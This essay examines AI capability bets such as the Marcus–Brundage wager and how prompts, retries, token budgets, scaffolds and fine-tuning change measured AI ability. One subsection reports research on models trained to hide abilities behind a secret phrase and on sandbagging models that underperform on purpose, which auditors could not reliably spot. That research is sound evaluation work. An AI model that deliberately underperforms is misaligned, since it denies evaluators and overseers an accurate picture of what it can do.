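Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI could do ten tasks, including writing a novel that deserves a Pulitzer Prize. No leaderboard measures that, so they left the verdict to a panel of judges. Marcus and Brundage set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

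| Task | Standard | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Watch a new film | Follow the plot, know when to laugh, summarise without spoilers or inventions | Not mentioned |
| Read a new novel | Reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Not mentioned |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | New York Times quality, no obvious inventions | Not mentioned |
| Play almost any new video game | Master the basics within minutes or hours, solve original puzzles | Not mentioned |
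| Write legal briefs | Persuasive, no invented cases | Not mentioned |
| Write a program of over 10,000 lines | Reliably free of bugs | A non-expert user may take part |
| Write books, fiction and non-fiction | Pulitzer calibre | Little or none |
| Write screenplays | Oscar calibre | Little or none |
| Make scientific discoveries | Nobel calibre, "paradigm-shifting" | Little or none |
| Formalise proofs from the mathematical literature | A computer can check them | Not mentioned |

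Brundage wins only if AI completes at least eight of the ten tasks. Three of the ten require prize-winning work, so AI must produce at least one such book, screenplay or discovery even if it completes the other seven tasks. At 10 to 1, he should be at least 91% confident of winning. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave him a 17% chance. Both men have promised to donate their money whoever wins, so Brundage is risking his choice of charity rather than the $20,000.

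### The challenge to Elon Musk

Four of the tasks go back to June 2022. Elon Musk had tweeted that AGI would probably arrive by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) listed five tests that Marcus had compiled with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. For Musk to win, an AI had to pass three of them. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched Marcus's stake and other supporters raised the total to $500,000, but Musk didn't reply.

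The film, novel, program and proof tasks all come from that list, the last two almost word for word. Marcus and Brundage dropped the fifth task, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the bet to depend on robots. The 2022 list didn't specify a budget, a judge or a limit on attempts, so Musk would still have had those terms to negotiate if he had accepted.

Marcus tried again in 2024, challenging Musk over a prediction that AI would be smarter than any one person by the end of the next year. Marcus's *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* reports that an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) writes that he offered Musk a million dollars on each prediction and never got an answer.

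### How much effort the terms allow

The Brundage bet has clauses on effort that the 2022 challenge lacked. Developers may tailor a system somewhat to a task, since people also study screenplays before writing a good one. But "the costs must be reasonable", and the terms suggest a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task.

The judges have to decide whether each task is "technically feasible" within that budget, even if nobody has attempted it. This removes the risk that the bet depends on someone making an attempt, which worried traders before the 2025 mathematics olympiad, when nobody knew whether a company would enter. But the judges may have to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run. Running all ten themselves could take $10 million and 100 person-weeks, and the bet is worth only $22,000, so they will probably rely on whatever companies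 and hobbyists have published.

The terms also bar "10 completely separate systems". Read literally, this would allow nine, which can't be what the bettors meant. A more realistic question is whether one model with ten scaffolds counts as ten systems. Harding and Sharadin would count a complex enough scaffold as part of a new model, but most people would call Claude with a legal database and Claude with a proof checker the same AI. The terms let the judges decide how general the winning system or systems are, and that discretion is useful here.

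### The 10,000-line program

"Bug-free" is a very strict standard. If a system makes an average of one random mistake per 1,000 lines, a 10,000-line program has about a 0.005% chance of being bug-free. For even odds, the system would have to average one mistake in about 14,400 lines, and "reliably" presumably means better than even odds. Few professional programmers could do this, so a judge might accept a program that passes a thorough set of tests.

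The verdict also depends on when the judge assesses the work. The AI may work with a non-expert user, who will complain when something breaks. Suppose the first version has six bugs and the AI fixes them over two weeks as the user reports them. A judge who would fail the first version might pass the final one.

The budget could make the task trivial. Ten person-weeks is about 50 working days, long enough for a programmer writing 200 lines a day to produce the whole program without any AI. The allowance only makes sense if people spend it setting up the system, not repairing its output, but the terms don't specify this.

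The computing allowance raises a similar problem with retries. At $1,000 an attempt, $1 million buys a thousand programs, and one of them might be flawless. If the judges run hidden tests on all thousand and pick the best, they are making the selection for the system, like the oracle in pass@k. An ordinary user without those tests couldn't tell which program to keep. The word "reliably" is a good reason to require the system to choose its own final version.

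### The formalised proofs

The original proof task covered "arbitrary" proofs from the literature. The bettors softened it after Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, raised concerns and discussed them with Davis. An AI now has to formalise 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The papers may use only results that are already in libraries of formal mathematics, or that can be traced back to those libraries by reading at most N more pages. The terms give N as "TBA".

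A perfect score on 20 papers is demanding with one attempt at each and much easier with several. If each attempt has an independent 70% chance of success, the chances are:

| Attempts per paper | Chance of 20 out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 5 | 95% |

The lower rows are optimistic because real papers vary in difficulty, and every retry could fail on one hard paper. But retries are easier to defend here than for the program, because Lean rejects faulty proofs and the system can check on its own which attempt worked.

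Lean can't check that the formal statement means the same thing as the one in the paper. Mowshowitz similarly warns in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Lean proofs don't guarantee that results prove what they assert. Someone still has to compare the statements, and judges could disagree about whether that comparison counts as human help.

AI was already formalising difficult work by the summer of 2026. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* quotes an account of a mathematician who refused to read a 12-page AI-written argument until somebody put it into Lean, and who heard four hours later that Claude Fable had done it. In November, Levent Alpöge got Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a stronger form of the famous Riemann hypothesis. The Lean code is 17.4 million lines long, according to Aaronson (2026)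 in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

These proofs were AI-generated, while the bet is about proofs already in the literature. Formalising a long new argument seems at least as hard as formalising many published ones, so these examples are strong evidence that the task is feasible, but they don't show that an AI would succeed on 20 papers someone else picked.

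### The bet a year before its deadline

The prize-winning tasks now matter most. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best candidate for a Nobel-calibre discovery. However, mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and a strict judge might say that a proof isn't a "scientific" discovery. That seems too literal, because a result can be of Nobel calibre without being eligible for the prize.

It is harder to decide whether the proof involved "little or no" human help. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the Lean community has verified the proof, and discusses in a separate section how much Alpöge mattered.

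The video game task is also open to argument. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that in June Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. But the game is old, and 50 hours counts as "minutes or hours" only on a generous reading. In the card game Slay the Spire, agents with software built for the game won six of ten runs at the easiest setting and none of 21 at a slightly harder one. Near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence for Brundage because its games are unfamiliar and come without instructions, though the games are small.

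Marcus remained skeptical in September 2026. He wrote that machines still make things up, which matters for the bet's obituary and legal-brief tasks, and that the smartest people can write Pulitzer-worthy books. Brundage has until the end of 2027, but he needs nearly every disputed task to be decided in his favor.

### Litt's bet on mathematics papers

Litt made his own bet in March 2025, giving Tamay Besiroglu odds of 3 to 1 that AI wouldn't be able to write top-tier mathematics papers by 2030. Besiroglu, who had bet against fast AI progress in 2022 and conceded, was now betting on it. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750, so Litt needed to be more than 75% confident to expect a profit.

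*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) is a Manifold market on whether the best models of March 2030 will be capable of writing number theory papers as good as those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. The models must work autonomously, with "no detailed guidance relevant to the mathematics research", and spend at most $100,000 on computing per paper. Litt will judge the result.

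He explained in the comments that the budget was a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician write such a paper. He also expected the ability to be repeatable, though he thought an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis "or something" should be enough. A trader asked whether repeatable meant that a few thousand runs would produce more than one good paper, or that the expected cost per good paper would be at most $100,000. Someone, apparently Litt, chose the second.

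That answer accounts for failed attempts. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of a success is c ÷ p. A system that costs $2,000 an attempt could fail 49 times out of 50 and still meet the limit.

Litt soon changed his mind, writing in February 2026 that he expected to lose (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). He conceded in early August, days after OpenAI announced in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that an unreleased version of Astra had solved or made major progress on ten open problems. He told Be Giant, "It still has not happened, but I expect it will happen very soon."

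He was right that the August results didn't meet the terms. None of the fields OpenAI listed was number theory, and people had prepared the manuscripts with the model. Human help is unclear even for the formal proofs, since OpenAI writes both that the model formalised each argument and that its staff helped. A similar doubt arose over a forecast on Planned Obsolescence that AI probably wouldn't write a paper fit for a top journal in 2026. Its author thought AI had beaten the forecast "in spirit", but called the result ambiguous because readers doubted that AI could explain its research well enough.

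Cost was a smaller obstacle. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. That could be the total for all ten, though Willison (2026) took it as the cost of each. Even on his reading, OpenAI would have needed about 490 failures at the same price to push the average cost of a success above $100,000. The failures may have cost more than the successes, and the figure leaves out the work on the manuscripts, but $2,000 per solution is far below $100,000.

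Alpöge then used Fable to solve five of the ten problems within a day, with a generic prompt and no internet. Mowshowitz quotes him describing the setup as "totally autonomous". But Alpöge knew that an AI had just solved those five problems, and choosing problems that an AI can solve is a form of help, even though it isn't in the prompt.

Litt had also assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any other. By August he thought this was "definitely not true", because models were doing excellent work in only a small part of mathematics. In 2025 he had foreseen that models might succeed in some parts of number theory but not others, and had promised to favour Besiroglu if the result was unclear. Three months after he conceded, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, the example he had given.

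### What judges can and can't do

Litt's bet ended amicably because he was prepared to rule against himself. Marcus and Brundage chose a panel, so their bet doesn't depend on either of them doing the same. Judges can also go by a term's purpose when its wording fails, as with the nine systems or the missing Nobel Prize in mathematics. A panel in 2022 could have decided whether robots could replace people in the image bet before anyone claimed the money.

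Experts don't always agree. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes First Proof, a test in which mathematicians gave AI companies ten unpublished results to prove within a week. OpenAI's model seemed to get five right and Google's six, but experts disagreed about one of Google's proofs, so Google's lead depended on which experts one asked. Judges will surely disagree about less clear-cut work too, such as a novel.

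The published terms of the Brundage bet don't include a voting rule. Suppose each of three judges has an independent 40% chance of finding a novel worthy of a Pulitzer. The novel would pass 35% of the time by majority vote, but only 6% of the time if the vote had to be unanimous.

The terms don't name any judges either. Marcus and Brundage have to agree on the judges, and by the end of 2027 whoever expects to lose will have a reason to reject candidates. The image bet named a judge and a reserve, so Alexander could turn to Gwern when he couldn't reach Chen.

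Judges also can't see attempts that nobody reports. OpenAI's Noam Brown admitted that the company had tried other major problems without success, but Willison noted that OpenAI didn't say how many. Those failures matter a great deal for any task that AI must do "reliably", though not for the claim that AI can make a great discovery. A panel could ask for the full record, but an AI company has little reason to provide it to settle somebody else's $22,000 bet.

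## How far effort moves measured ability

Judges and bettors often see a result but not the work behind it, so it helps to know how much each kind of effort usually adds. The disputes so far suggest that effort adds a lot, with gaps of about 40 to 80 percentage points on the A::B puzzle, ARC and the olympiad problems. But those gaps compare a fairly plain attempt with one by someone who was trying hard to win and had changed several things at once.

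Controlled experiments, which change one thing and hold the rest fixed, mostly find smaller gaps. The same kind of effort can add 20 points on one test and nothing on another. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, argues that a capability claim without the elicitation details is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

### Gains expressed as training compute

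*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to put all these gains on one scale. It reviewed published results on tools, prompting, scaffolds, answer selection and extra training data, and estimated a compute-equivalent gain for each technique, meaning how many times as much training compute the developer would have needed to get the same improvement. For example, if scores rise four points with each doubling of training compute, a better prompt that adds ten points is equivalent to 2.5 doublings, or about 5.7 times as much training compute.

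Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a 2025 checklist from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the same range. The figures probably overstate the gain from an average technique, since researchers tend to publish techniques that worked. The protocol addresses this by having AISI's researchers set a baseline, run a pilot and write up negative results.

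A bettor also can't predict the gain in points from a compute-equivalent gain alone, because it depends on how steeply S rises, and S hardly rises near a test's maximum score.

### Prompt wording and format

The wording of a prompt could greatly change GPT-3's results, but it often matters little for recent reasoning models on tests with short answers. Testers use different instructions when they give models the GPQA science questions, but when Epoch AI compared leading developers' own scores with its results for the same models, it found no statistically significant differences.

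Prompt wording matters more when graders want a full argument. MathArena ran xAI's Grok 4 on the 2025 olympiad problems with the same best-of-32 selection as the other models it tested, and Grok scored 12%. Most of its drafts gave a final answer with no proof. xAI then suggested a short prompt that it had used in training, and the score rose to 21%, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, a report that xAI paid for. The new prompt made the answers look more like proofs, but Grok still earned only partial credit, never more than 3 out of 7 on a problem. The prompt could therefore have changed the result of a bet on Grok's score, but not of a bet on whether it would solve a problem.

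Small changes to the question can matter more than changes to the instructions. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) told models how many brothers and sisters a girl called Alice has, then asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers tested GPT-4 on four versions that differed only in the numbers, running each version 60 times. It answered one version correctly almost every time and another almost never.

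GPT-4's results still varied widely between versions of the question when it was told to think carefully or to give only the answer. The models tested could answer simpler questions built on the same sentence, such as how many siblings Alice has, so the numbers themselves weren't the problem. A bet on a single version would have been a near-certain win or loss, depending on the version. Some reasoning models, including o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on average, but their results still varied a lot. All of these models are now old.

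### Repeated attempts and choosing among them

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, try to fix software bugs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250 attempts per bug. If all the bugs had been equally hard, 250 attempts would have fixed practically every one, so the model must have had almost no chance of fixing many of them.

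In the 56% figure, a bug counts as fixed if any of the 250 attempts passed the tests. On tasks with no automatic test, Brown and colleagues had to choose an answer by majority vote, as Google did with Minerva, or use a second model to score the candidates. Both methods stopped improving after a few hundred samples.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) have since tried several kinds of extra effort on stronger models. They ran six Claude and GPT models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model could submit new answers within a run until it began repeating itself or ran out of tokens. They also estimated the effect of splitting one long run's tokens across ten short runs. The table gives the average gain in percentage points.

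| Benchmark | Resubmitting within a run | Ten short runs instead of one long one | Larger token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 17 | 19 | 12 (from 64,000 to 5 million) |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 14 | 28 | 0.3 (from 16,000 to 10 million) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 14 | 3 | 0.3 (from 16 million to 30 million) |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 | 6 | 1 (from 7.3 million to 10 million) |
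| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 6 | 3 | 12 (from 1 million to 10 million) |

The columns overlap, so they can't be added together. Ten short runs helped most on the two benchmarks where the model answers a question. They helped much less where the model has to build up work over many steps, because a short run may end before the work is done.

A user would probably gain less than the table suggests, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any submission was right. This again amounts to having someone who knows the answer choose the submission. When they scored only the first or last submission from models that got no feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

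On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the software showed the model whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it didn't. Two bettors who agree to allow "several tries" may therefore have very different tests in mind.

On hard research problems, the number of attempts can determine whether a model appears to have an ability. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki wrote a problem for the hardest part of FrontierMath, drawing on about 20 years of work. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 on it eleven times, and only the last run solved it. *GPT-5.4 Cracked a 20-Year Math Problem*, from Garry's List, quotes posts in which Naskręcki writes that each run tried a slightly different tactic and only one reached the conclusion that made a solution possible. He read that solution and called it good mathematics, so it wasn't a lucky guess.

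One success in eleven is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.2% to 41%. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model succeeds in at least two of five runs. If GPT-5.4's true rate were one in eleven, it would pass that test only 7% of the time. Naskręcki calls such successes "early birds" and expects later models to repeat them more consistently.

### Inference budget

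In the table, the gains from larger budgets look tiny for the two software benchmarks, partly because testers already allow so many tokens on them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on those two benchmarks by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues started from budgets of 7.3 million and 16 million tokens and found almost no further gain. Anyone who quotes an elicitation gap should therefore give its starting point as well as its size.

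Hacking tasks show the clearest gains. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that the institute ran in parallel with the security firm Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points, much as it did for Greenblatt's programs on ARC. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. One run is therefore cheap for a bettor, but five runs on each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500.

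Token budgets also affect the time horizon, a popular summary of what AI agents can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. AISI uses a stricter version for hacking tasks that requires an 80% success rate. It found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the best models.

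The token budget matters because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. A low cap therefore rules out the longest tasks first. One simulated attack on a computer network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A bet that a model would finish it within 10 million tokens would almost certainly have lost, however skilled the model was.

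AISI has nevertheless kept the 2.5-million cap for some comparisons because, without it, models succeed so often on the existing tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The cap is sensible for comparing models under equal conditions but poorly suited to finding out what the best model can do.

A bigger budget doesn't necessarily help an agent that has already made a mistake. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares two security benchmarks. On Cybench, which tests attacks, more spending led to more exploration and more successes. On BOTS v1, which tests defence, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score while spending less than some weaker competitors. When agents spent more, they were often just running further searches after missing the key piece of evidence.

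Sometimes the prompt itself specifies how much work the model should do. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture not only encouraged GPT-5.6 Sol but also told it to use as many as 64 agents in parallel and to spend at least eight hours before "even thinking of returning or giving up". If all 64 agents ran for eight hours, that would be 512 agent-hours of work. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland described most of the prompt as an attempt to get the model to put in the effort. The proof shows that the combination worked, but measuring how much the encouragement contributed would require running the prompt several times with the encouragement and several times without it.

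### Scaffolds, tools and connections

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a test for assistants that browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. One scaffold, ReAct, was a plain loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. Another made the model write a plan first. The third split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater.

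On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 14 points between its best and worst scaffolds, and GPT-5.5's by 6. When Starace left out runs affected by a software fault, the gap for Opus doubled to 28 points. The plain-loop scaffold had a different browsing tool, which may explain part of the difference. Starace had switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money. A scaffold that forces a model to plan may help less when the model already reasons before acting.

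Starace also cites a comparison by Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62% with a lot. But a more elaborate scaffold isn't always better. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether two polished commercial coding tools would beat METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. METR randomly resampled its data many times to see how much the results depended on chance. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, or about half. GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Giving Opus four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed the result.

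METR's agents work alone, while Claude Code and Codex are mostly for people who check in as the work proceeds. GPT-5 sometimes ended its Codex runs by offering more help, though no user was there to reply. The test is therefore good evidence about unattended work, but it may underestimate how well the tools perform when a programmer checks in.

Outside testers also can't be sure they have found a model's best setup. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon paper and less on the others. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on what OpenAI said about elicitation.

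Scaffolds with similar success rates can also differ greatly in how many tokens they use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that switching scaffolds changed a model's pass rate by at most 8 points, but changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40. If a bet sets a tight spending limit, a model could therefore fail with one scaffold and succeed with another, even if both work about equally well without the limit.

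Even the connection to the model can change a score. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test with simulated customers, between its own interface and the standard one. When Epoch AI tested the same open models through different hosting companies, some companies cut answers short, and others returned errors that counted as failures. One company never received the reasoning-effort setting, so low, medium and high all gave the same score. A bettor who specified "high effort" with that company would have lost the benefit without seeing an error message.

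### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, can have the largest effect. It is also the hardest to interpret, because it can teach a new ability as well as bring out an old one. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Nezhurina and colleagues provide an example of each difficulty. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, got none of the Alice questions right until they trained it on similar questions, after which it did well on all the versions. That training could easily have taught the model how to solve them. They also tested a model that other researchers had trained on a small set of worked reasoning unrelated to Alice. Models of that kind did better than conventional ones on the Alice questions, though their scores still fluctuated between versions. Because the training didn't include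 the puzzle, this is better evidence that fine-tuning can bring out what a model has already learned.

### Searching for abilities that researchers have hidden

When a search for an ability fails, an ordinary test can't show whether the ability was missing or the search was poor. Researchers can find out by planting the ability themselves. They take a model that is good at a task and train it to do badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. They know what the model can really do, because they can use the phrase. Then they or another team try to raise its score without the phrase. The share of the ability they recover is

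(score after the search − score while hidden) ÷ (score with the phrase − score while hidden).

If a model scores 60% with the phrase and 10% without it, and a week of prompting raises the lower score to 20%, the prompting has recovered a fifth of the 50-point gap. In an ordinary test, the same week would look like a success because the score doubled.

Repeating this with many models gives a miss rate, m, which is the share of hidden abilities that a search fails to find. It shows how much a failed search should change someone's mind. If the chance that a model has an ability was q before the search, then after a failed search it is

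qm ÷ (qm + 1 − q).

If a bettor starts at even odds that a model has a capability, a failed search for it lowers that chance to 17% when the search has a 20% miss rate. With an 80% miss rate, the chance falls only to 44%, so the failure is far from decisive.

How much ability a test misses depends on the elicitation method and the task. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to recover the whole of a hidden ability. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) hid abilities in a way that was harder to undo. Prompting still recovered them on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning worked. Most bettors only write prompts, so they could have missed the programming ability completely.

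In AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team couldn't reliably tell which ones. Training on a single correct example restored those models' full performance. But it sometimes raised the scores of the ordinary models too, so a higher score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

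These miss rates apply only roughly to ordinary models, because a model trained to fail differs from one that needs a better scaffold or more time. The samples are also small, so even a method that found the ability in all ten planted models could have a true miss rate as high as 26%.

### Ceiling and floor scores on easy questions

Extra attempts and larger budgets raise a model's ceiling, the best score it can reach. Its floor is the score it gets when it has to be right every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured both for 18 models on questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture aren't steaming.

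The benchmark has 136 families of four closely related questions. Kelly and colleagues ran each model six times on each question and estimated the chance that it would answer correctly four times out of four. For each family, they multiplied the four estimates to get the chance of 16 correct answers in 16 runs. The table shows the averages for five of the models.

| Model | One run | At least one of four | All four | All 16 across a family |
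|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single run but averaged only 86% on the strictest measure. Part of that drop is expected, because even rare mistakes add up over repeated attempts. If Astra's mistakes were random, it would get all 16 attempts at a question right only 70% of the time. Its actual rate is 92%, because its mistakes cluster on a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. Retrying those questions rarely helps, so allowing four attempts raises its score by only a tenth of a point. Flash-Lite makes far more scattered mistakes and gains 15 points.

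For nearly every pairing of model and family, the model could answer at least one of the family's four questions. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, but the models had hardly any trouble with the other three. This doesn't prove that rewording a question would let a model answer it after failing, because some of the variants change the picture or the correct answer as well as the words.

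The floor scores are also lower than they would be on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, someone with that success rate on each question would get all four questions in a family right only 68% of the time. Nobody tested people on whole families, so there is no human floor to compare with the models' 86%.

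Very high reliability is hard to measure. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it doesn't publish a 99% time horizon because that would take many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

### Whether the gap is closing

The benefit of trying again seems to be shrinking. On all five benchmarks in the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, newer models gained less than older ones from ten short runs, though with only six models the trend is uncertain. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. The best models now get most easy questions right the first time, and they get much more out of one long attempt at a hard question.

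The benefit of a larger token budget is growing. AISI estimates that progress in hacking among models released over the past year looks about 60% faster with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. Someone who sets odds using low-budget scores will therefore underestimate both today's models and how quickly they are improving.

Opus, the strongest Claude model in the test, gained the most from a structured scaffold on the harder questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 also depended heavily on the harness.

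The task now mostly determines which kinds of effort are worthwhile. On short text questions, retries and clever wording add little for the best models. Extra attempts still help with expert and medical questions if someone can recognise the right answer. Long tasks such as hacking need a large budget and a scaffold that can use it, and research mathematics may also need many attempts.

Extra reasoning helps least on questions about pictures. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers in the tests by Kelly and colleagues. When they raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its floor score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

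A newer model can also depend more on its settings than the one it replaces. When effort was reduced from the highest setting to the lowest, GPT-6 Astra's floor score across all the questions fell by 2.5 points, to about 81%, while GPT-6.2 Astra's fell by at least 18 points, to 74% or less. On these figures, a bet that the newer model is more reliable would win at the highest setting and lose at the lowest.

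## Terms that let a capability bet be settled

In each of the seven cases so far, people left open a term that they could have written down at the start.

| Claim | Term left open | Who decided | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image generator will draw three of five scenes by June 2025 | Whether robots may replace people | Gwern, the named judge | Alexander won, after retracting an earlier claim |
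| GPT-4 will fail to explain a new chess rule | How to mark an answer with good and bad points | Nobody | Nobody scored the forecast |
| GPTs will never solve the A::B puzzle | Length of the row | Taelin | Taelin conceded |
| GPT-4 or Claude Opus will solve half of ARC in 2024 | Whether a script around the model counts | The market's creator, using ARC Prize's leaderboard | The leaderboard pointed to no |
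| An AI will win olympiad gold by 2025 | Number of parallel attempts | Either bettor, by acknowledging success | Christiano conceded |
| AI will reach two of seven milestones by 2026 | Whether a majority-vote score on MATH counts | The bettors | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded early |
| AI will do eight of ten expert tasks by the end of 2027 | Who the judges are and how they vote | A panel | Still open |

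Most of these gaps concern how the test is run or marked, not what the model has to do. In the A::B contest, nobody could dispute a correct answer, but entrants still argued about many other things. People also didn't write terms more carefully when more money was at stake, since the $100 image bet named its judge and the $22,000 bet between Marcus and Brundage doesn't.

Gaps in the terms did the least harm in bets between two people when the loser was willing to concede. They did more harm in public markets, where strangers had bet on different interpretations of the same sentence.

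### Which "can", which model and which prompt

Bettors first have to decide whether "can" means with an agreed prompt, with any prompt within limits, or in ordinary use, because this determines which other terms they need. Choosing one meaning also makes the bet less interesting. Two people who disagree about whether AI can do a job may not care what one person can get a model to do in ten hours, and could fairly object that the precise bet misses their disagreement. But no test could settle the broad question, so they would do better to make two or three precise bets.

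The terms should give the model's exact version, its reasoning-effort setting and how the tester will access it, because a product name can cover several models. They should also say whether a combination of models counts as one AI. A trader on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* asked whether several language models working together would count, and others replied that any AI system would. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists one such system, ProofCouncil, which uses five models from three companies.

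If a bet is about a model that doesn't exist yet, the terms can include a rule for choosing one, such as any model on public sale on a certain date. Companies withdraw old versions, so the terms also need a rule for replacing a model that is no longer available.

For a fixed-prompt bet, the parties should save the exact text in a file. For an any-prompt bet, they need a maximum length and a rule on what help the prompt may contain. Tight limits can spoil the test, as in the Lonpos market, where a model might have failed because it couldn't make out the pieces. A sensible compromise is to always ban answers to the test questions but let the prompt explain the method, unless the bet is about whether the model can find the method itself. The person who writes the prompt can post its hash before anyone releases the questions.

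### Attempts, tools and money

The terms should set the number of attempts, who picks the answer that counts, and how much the attempts may cost. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. With one attempt, $300 and 72 hours per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, which raised the total to five at a cost of over $220,000. It reports the extra solutions separately from the score. The outcome of a bet that Astra would solve at least three problems therefore depends on whether the further attempts count.

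The extra money seems to have mattered more than the extra attempts. Astra solved the original two problems on all ten attempts, each time for less than $300. Every solution to the three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384, so more attempts under the $300 limit would probably have added little.

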